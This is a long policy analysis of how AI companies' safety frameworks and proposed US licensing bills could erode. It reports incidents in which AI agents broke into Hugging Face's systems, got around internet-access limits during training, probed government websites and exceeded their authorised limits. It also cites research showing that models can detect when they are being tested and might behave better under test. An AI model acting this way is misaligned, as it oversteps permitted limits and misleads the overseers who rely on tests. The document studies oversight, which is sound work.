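In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice already in use among the twelve.

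They also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. These gaps make erosion hard to detect. For example, outsiders can't tell when a company has raised its maximum acceptable risk if it never stated that maximum.

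Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company can keep using a safeguard after deleting it from its policy, or neglect one that the policy still includes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses more than written commitments in its AI Safety Index, which had 33 indicators in six areas when Stelling and colleagues described it. Scores based on the text alone are better evidence of what a company has promised than of how safe its models are.

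### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out increasingly strict levels of safeguards for increasingly capable models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not follow the safety procedures required for its models' capabilities.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. If it lacked the safeguards required for a dangerous model, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. Zhu counts this as an unannounced weakening of the pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models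 without adequate safeguards. Each reading is partly right, because the revised policy allowed a substitute for the missing safeguards but still required a pause in training in some circumstances.

The 2024 revision also raised the longest interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six. Anthropic openly gave a sensible reason for the change, which was that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of improving their tests.

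### A security change eight days before a release

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards, known as ASL-3. The standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It already did not cover the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The change extended that exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

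Eight days after this change lowered the standard, the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic argued that protection against these insiders wasn't warranted. In its view, the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get a model without its safeguards and use it to help make weapons. They were more likely to do this by tricking the model than by stealing it, and few employees would be able to steal it anyway. This is a reasonable argument about the most likely route to harm. But having few possible thieves doesn't reduce the harm a theft could do. A single insider who stole the weights could permanently remove the safeguards and give the weights to many people at once.

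### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said its tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also said American politics had turned toward competition and growth, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

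Anthropic's central argument was that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the dilemma in the race model. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen", but it was changing the policy because it expected to face that choice.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones. For example, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves changed from a company commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. The earlier policy also said that if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would make a written case that the risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 raised the threshold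 to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the commitment to write such a case.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it used only internally. The goals aren't binding, and an outside expert must review a report only in special cases, so the company still largely evaluates its own work.

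The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable but justifying the model's release anyway would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

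They came to view the update more favourably than they had at first. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Keeping a promise to pause that the company didn't expect to honour would have given it a reason to downplay risks whenever the promise applied. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why.

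Honesty about a promise is valuable, but it doesn't replace the protection the promise gave. Anthropic could have been honest and still bound itself more tightly. Williams and Freund suggest it could have committed to a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models.

Anthropic has continued to adjust the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even where the policy didn't require it to. In July it promised to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. The other staff still get a version with few deletions. The July revision also narrowed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI keeps it at the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic wouldn't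 treat the threshold as crossed for that reason alone. It still would if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. This comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what already exists, rather than total risk. A company that uses it may lower its safeguards after a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

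Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its safety requirements only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025, with more conditions. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

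Requiring a company to keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's does little to limit how far it can weaken them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 90%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 91% and still be ahead, although nine times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only its own judgement of the overall risk could prevent this.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard is pointless if criminals can use another model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the criminals know the other model is dangerous, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The company also has to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from the outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't determined whether its own model had passed the threshold.

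The argument is weaker still for accidents, because they increase with the number of people who use a model. If a missing safeguard leads to one serious injury per million users, a company with 10 million users will cause 10 injuries. A competitor with 100 million users that also omits the safeguard will cause 100 more. The risk of losing control of an AI system can also accumulate across companies. If six companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of a loss of control, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%, even if each company considers 1% a small addition.

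Under Meta's first framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be essential to the catastrophe, so on a literal reading neither would be critical. The result resembles predicate creep in medical devices. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could set the standard for the rest, or that small increases in risk could build up unnoticed. They add that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

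Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed its clause, so the company now starts with weaker commitments and promises more in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, and a single careless competitor with such a model is enough to release Anthropic from both promises.

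### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

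OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

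These decisions are evidence that competitive pressure does not always override caution. Both companies accepted delays despite close competition, and Anthropic did so six months after dropping its general commitment to pause. The caution of Stelling and colleagues therefore applies in both directions, since a company's practice can be stricter than its written policy.

But both companies acted after their agents had caused or attempted real intrusions, or after tests had exposed a specific fault. Stopping then is easier than stopping over an ambiguous test warning, the situation Anthropic described when it explained version 3.0. The companies also decided for themselves how much to pause and when to resume. NASA grounded the shuttle after Challenger, but its standards for foam strikes still weakened afterward.

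### Europe's delay and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to meet safety standards for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as choosing among job applicants. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

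The timing looks bad, but European lawmakers postponed the duties in public, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Lawmakers set new dates, so the duties will apply without another vote. By the tests for erosion, this looks like an open decision to accept a temporary loss of protection. A second postponement for the same reason would be harder to defend, because the EU will have had more than a year to finish the standards.

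Another part of the Act became stronger that week. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that safety frameworks cover. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Zhu explains that signatories of the EU's code of practice must also send the Commission's AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, with an account of how and why it changed.

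For the most capable models, the new powers therefore matter more than the delay, because they let an outside authority punish a company that ignores its duties. A company can still release a model without the Commission's prior approval, so the powers don't create a licensing regime. The code's requirement may also be too weak to prevent unannounced changes, since a company can describe a revision in general terms without listing every commitment it loosened. Zhu proposes that regulators require such a list. In his data, companies failed to fully announce 60% of changes before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards, although eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

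In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026) reports that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord adds some public pressure on the companies, but they keep control of their own frameworks.

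### Which changes were erosion?

OpenAI's weaker commitment to outside access is the clearest case. OpenAI left the change out of its changelog, which therefore contains no reason or new evidence for it. The change should be presumed to be erosion, even though OpenAI could restore the commitment at any time and may still give outsiders access in practice.

Anthropic's security change of May 2025 is a closer case. The company published its reasons, so the presumption doesn't apply automatically. But it offered an argument about likely threats without new evidence, and it denied that the change significantly affected the risk, so it can't claim to have openly accepted more danger. It could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard, but it waited until eight days before the standard first applied. On the public record, this was probably erosion, though only a little if Anthropic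 is right about how thieves and weapon-makers would behave.

Anthropic's decision to end its general commitment to pause is easier to defend. It explained the decision at length, described what it had learned from two years of testing and made the change before it reached the higher danger levels. It also promised to publish its view of the overall risk, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. That comes close to an open decision to accept more risk, although the people who would bear the risk had no say.

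The defence doesn't cover everything in version 3.0. Zhu found 86 substantive changes, 27 of which Anthropic didn't mention in its account of the revision. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet. Anthropic had good reason to keep that list, since it had justified version 3.0 by saying that thresholds had proved hard to define.

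## Which mechanism would most threaten an AI licensing regime?

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework, so several members of Congress want to put the approval standard into law, but they had not succeeded by 1 December 2026. Democrats had just won both chambers, but President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

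### What the bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Anthropic then gave members of Congress a draft bill of its own. The three proposals would put control of the bar in different hands:

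| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the covered systems | Congress, by computing power; a Commerce Department official may only raise the threshold | Congress defines superintelligence; a new department writes rules for other advanced AI | Congress, by the size of the model and its developer |
| Who tests | Private verifiers, licensed by the government and hired by the largest developers | The new department runs the review process | Registered outside evaluators, whom developers may pay |
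| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The new department, by refusing approval | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| At what level of harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Superintelligence banned outright; no level yet set for other models | Similar figures, but only for three kinds of danger |

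Only the Sanders-Casar bill would create a licensing regime for AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would require federal approval before anyone could deploy an advanced system, and that it is unlikely to pass. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the verifiers, so a company could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary stopped it.

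Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Because a duty of care is broad, later officials and judges could change what it requires without a vote in Congress.

### Where the bar could move

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review that threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. This is the wrong direction if better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, a ninth of the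 threshold, so the bill would not cover it. According to Congress Docket, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved.

The FRONTIER Act's written criterion is close to the decision rule p × H < B. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The criterion sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion in benefits from a model that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%. If the verifier doubled its estimate of the benefits, the limit would rise to 10%, even though the law and the model had not changed.

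The Act's emergency power puts the burden of proof on the government. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary decision, then for 90 days at a time. Each 90-day order would require a written finding that the danger was still imminent, so keeping a model off the market for a year would take at least four such findings. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove its case to get approval. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

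Anthropic's draft would make it harder still to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. None of the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed came near the draft's level of harm, so officials would have to predict a catastrophe without a precedent. The level could still be right, since the purpose is to act before a catastrophe happens.

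The reach of the Sanders-Casar bill depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A system that only matched human abilities would meet the first description but not the second. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. The bill would pause other advanced development until the new department had rules in place, so an administration that wanted to end the pause could write lenient rules.

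### How to compare the five mechanisms

All of these weak points could matter, but a regulator can't guard against them all equally. A mechanism is more dangerous if it works faster than anyone can correct it, if outsiders can't see it, and if no known rule or institution blocks it. Evidence from AI itself also counts, because a mechanism that weakened safety standards for drugs or ships might not do so for AI.

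### Industry influence

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that pursued the wrong goals. The interviews are good evidence of which channels experts notice, but they can't show how far companies have changed any particular policy.

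Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft bill sensible and said it went further than other leading developers had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic circulates AI bill among US lawmakers*. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A company may have good reasons to want a single national rule, since several different audits of the same model would cost more than one. But overriding state law would also remove a second regulator that might catch what federal regulators missed. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, which would keep much of that protection.

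A company's draft bill isn't proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that Anthropic's efforts moved the final law away from the public interest, and no final law exists. Stigler's theory also assumes that voters are largely inattentive. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity use, and those voters may not care who pays a verifier.

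Industry influence is probably most dangerous while Congress is writing the law, when a few words can allow a threshold to be raised but never lowered. Once the law is in force, legislators can limit influence with measures such as assigning testers to companies and paying the testers centrally, which worked in Gujarat.

### Tests that can't settle the question

In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found several ways in which FDA-style approval fits AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, many parties shape an AI system between training and use, and harm may spread from one system to others. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to kinds of harm that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell didn't rule out approval for AI, but they thought regulators would first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of AI rules.

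Patients in a drug trial take the same pill that pharmacies will later sell, but an AI model can become more capable after its test because its developer or users may give it new tools or better instructions. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in 2023. Most raised scores on the relevant tests more than training the model with five times the computation would have. A model that fails to perform a dangerous task during a test may therefore be able to do it a few months later.

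Tests also cover a tiny share of what people will ask a model. If testers hold 1,000 conversations with a model and none produces dangerous help, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If people have 100 million similar conversations with the model each day, that rate would mean 300,000 dangerous ones. Real testers choose harder questions than most users do, so their results are more informative than a random sample would be. But a thousand clean results still can't show that the rate is as low as a regulator might want for a product used this widely.

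AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that behaved better when tested could mislead a regulator even if its developer disclosed every result, though this study doesn't prove that a model will hide dangerous behaviour.

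The FRONTIER Act has good protections against concealment by companies. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check their findings. These rules would have helped reveal the 10-second result from Boeing's simulator test. They would help less when the company doesn't know the answer either. Anthropic gave this kind of uncertainty as one reason for dropping its promise to pause.

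Better tests could narrow the gap in evidence, but new models may arrive before those tests are ready. A regulator that has to decide on uncertain evidence will give more weight to other factors, such as the company's confidence or a competitor's product.

### Competition

Competition has the best-documented effect on AI safety promises so far, because companies have said it influenced them. Anthropic cited competition when it ended its general commitment to pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that by September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were at odds with Trump over calls for more federal oversight.

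Altman's changes of position may have been sincere, and they make sense if a company fears being the only one slowed down. A licensing regime can largely remove that fear within one country, because every company has to wait for the same approval. This is one of the best arguments for licensing. Voluntary safety frameworks can't do the same, because a careful company can't make its rivals wait.

Competition between countries is harder to stop. An American regulator can bar a Chinese company from selling its model in the United States, and the size of the market gives the regulator some leverage, just as California's market gave that state leverage over carmakers. But Americans can still download a model if its developer publishes the weights abroad, and the regulator can't make a Chinese laboratory delay its research.

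Officials would therefore face arguments that delay was helping China take the lead. The FRONTIER Act's criterion would allow them to count a lead over China as one of a model's anticipated benefits and accept more risk in return. A competitor can announce a new model in a day, while governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty and agree on how to check compliance. The Sanders-Casar bill would commit the United States to seek such agreements, but other countries would have to accept them.

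Competition is at least a visible reason to lower a standard. A president who wants to accept more risk to stay ahead of China can say so, and Congress can debate it. If they understand the risk and accept it openly, the lower standard isn't erosion, although people in other countries may bear the consequences without a say. The decision is much harder to defend if nobody knows how large the risk is.

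### Small steps and frequent releases

Past approvals could weaken safety standards faster for AI than for aircraft, because AI developers release products much more often. Suppose a regulator allows 2% more risk in each decision than in the one before. After 25 decisions, it allows about 1.6 times the original risk (1.02^25). Making 25 decisions takes 25 years at one a year, but only one year if five companies each submit five models a year. At that faster rate, the regulator allows about 7.2 times the original risk after four years.

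An accident may not occur in time to warn anyone. If the first standard allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per model, the regulator would have about a 97% chance of getting through all 100 decisions without a disaster. By then it would have a long record of success and a much weaker standard.

In February 2026 Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's revised policy. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. The best evidence that his prediction could come true is that several companies already let a competitor's model affect which safeguards they require.

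The FRONTIER Act partly blocks this kind of comparison. Its test for catastrophic risk excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, but not if the other source is a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exception to excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. Another clause, however, covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". The bill doesn't specify whether help from a competitor's chatbot counts as publicly available, and a lenient official could decide that it does.

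A fixed limit on risk would stop the drift in the example, provided the regulator could measure each model against it. If tests can't give a reliable estimate of a model's risk, officials are likely to compare the model with the last one they approved, because they already have records on it.

### The president of the day

American AI policy has already changed sharply with the presidency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety information on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Participation was voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes.

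In the same month, an export-control order suspended two of Anthropic's models, so the government could already stop a model without an AI licensing law. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from certain foreign recipients, and Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from public comment and ordinary court review. These exemptions let officials act quickly, which could be valuable in an emergency. But other developers can't learn what they must show from an order about two particular models, and officials need no public standard to suspend a model or restore it.

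The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this kind of discretion. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that broke this rule. But the rule would apply only if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason for the order. A president who restricted a model to keep it away from foreign users could argue that the rule didn't apply.

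The bill does less to address a government that refuses to act. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. A company could challenge an order in court, whereas the bill gives the public no similar way to challenge a decision not to issue one. State attorneys general could sue companies that broke the reporting rules, which would keep some enforcement outside the president's control, but they couldn't use those rules to block a dangerous model.

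An independent commission would once have been the obvious remedy, but since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can't count on being able to protect commissioners from dismissal. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead create a cabinet department, whose head the president could replace at any time. If the bill passed before January 2029, Trump would probably choose the department's first head.

### Which threat is greatest?

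For a licensing regime already in force, the greatest threat is that the regulator can't tell how dangerous a model is. The five mechanisms rank as follows:

| Rank | Mechanism | Speed compared with correction | Visibility | Known defence | Evidence in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator's lack of knowledge | New models may arrive faster than better tests | Low | Independent testers can expose hidden results, but not dangers that no test detects | Strong: Anthropic says its own tests left the question open |
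| 2 | Competition, mainly between countries | A release takes a day, a treaty takes years | High | One law for all companies at home; no treaty abroad | Strong: companies have cited it when weakening promises |
| 3 | A change of government | An order takes a day, an election can be four years away | High for orders, low for inaction | A detailed statute, courts and state enforcement, all with gaps | Strong for executive orders; no AI licensing law yet to test |
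| 4 | Past approvals | Each release can lower the bar a little | Low | A fixed maximum risk, if tests can measure it | Moderate: several frameworks refer to competitors' models |
| 5 | Industry influence | Usually years | Mixed | Assigned and centrally paid testers, funded critics | Mainly interviews and lobbying |

Even an honest licensing authority can't enforce a limit on risk that it can't measure. If it could measure the risk, it could hold every domestic company to the same limit, and Congress would know how much danger it was accepting if it raised the limit to compete with China. The order of the threats still isn't obvious, and there is a good case for putting competition first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knew the risk and took it anyway, so better tests alone would not have stopped the race, but that model had no regulator.

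The lack of knowledge also weakens the defences against the other mechanisms. A fixed maximum can't prevent drift if tests can't show when a model has crossed it. It will be harder for a court to fault a minister who calls a model safe, or for a critic to prove that a lenient decision served the industry.

The mechanisms would often act together. Suppose a company applies to release a model slightly more capable than its last one, and the tests for biological danger are inconclusive. The company points out that a Chinese rival released a similar model last month. The official knows that the president wants American companies to stay ahead, so she approves the model, noting that the last one caused no harm. The next application is then judged against this model. No one has lied or broken a rule, and it would be hard to say which mechanism lowered the standard.

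Industry influence comes last only because the ranking assumes the licensing law already exists. Before a law passes, it may come first, since it can block the law or weaken each of the defences in the table. It would also rank higher if verifiers proved more lenient toward the companies that paid them, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Other evidence could change the ranking too. Lack of knowledge would rank below competition if tests before release proved to predict harm in use and independent teams reached the same results. Competition would rank lower if there were a treaty with China that each side could verify. A change of government would rank higher if a new administration stopped enforcing a detailed AI statute and nobody could make it resume. Past approvals would rank higher if a regulator re-tested its latest approved models against its first standard and many failed.

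### The case against licensing

Some critics think licensing would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve, partly because it would protect large companies from new competitors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, compares AI verification to bridge inspection when only three firms are qualified to inspect and the wait for an appointment is nine months. A large developer can survive such a wait, but a new one may run out of money. The newsletter also relays a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. This is consistent with Stigler's prediction that established firms will support barriers to entry, though OpenAI could also back the provisions because it thinks they are needed.

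The FRONTIER Act answers part of this objection by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers, defined as companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A $20 million assessment would be at most 0.2% of that spending, compared with 10% for a company that spent $200 million. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. But a smaller developer could still release a dangerous model without a verifier's review. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for reviews of smaller developers' most capable models.

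Critics also fear that politicians would use licenses to reward friends and punish opponents. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. The dispute shows why a company might distrust an official who could block its products, though it doesn't show that the June export-control order was retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would give a company written reasons, a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and access to the courts. These protections address unfair refusals, but a licensing authority would also need to publish its reasons for approvals to guard against favouritism.

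The most difficult objection is that nobody can write a workable standard. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. As training becomes cheaper, more people can build a powerful model, and a licensing regime would have to control all of them. Current tests may also never be good enough to prove that a model is safe. Requiring proof could therefore turn licensing into a ban, while accepting whatever evidence developers can produce would give little protection.

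A regulator could take a middle course by first licensing a model for a small group of users, watching what happens and then deciding whether to allow wider use. This works only if the regulator can withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The regulator should therefore require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model through a service it controls.
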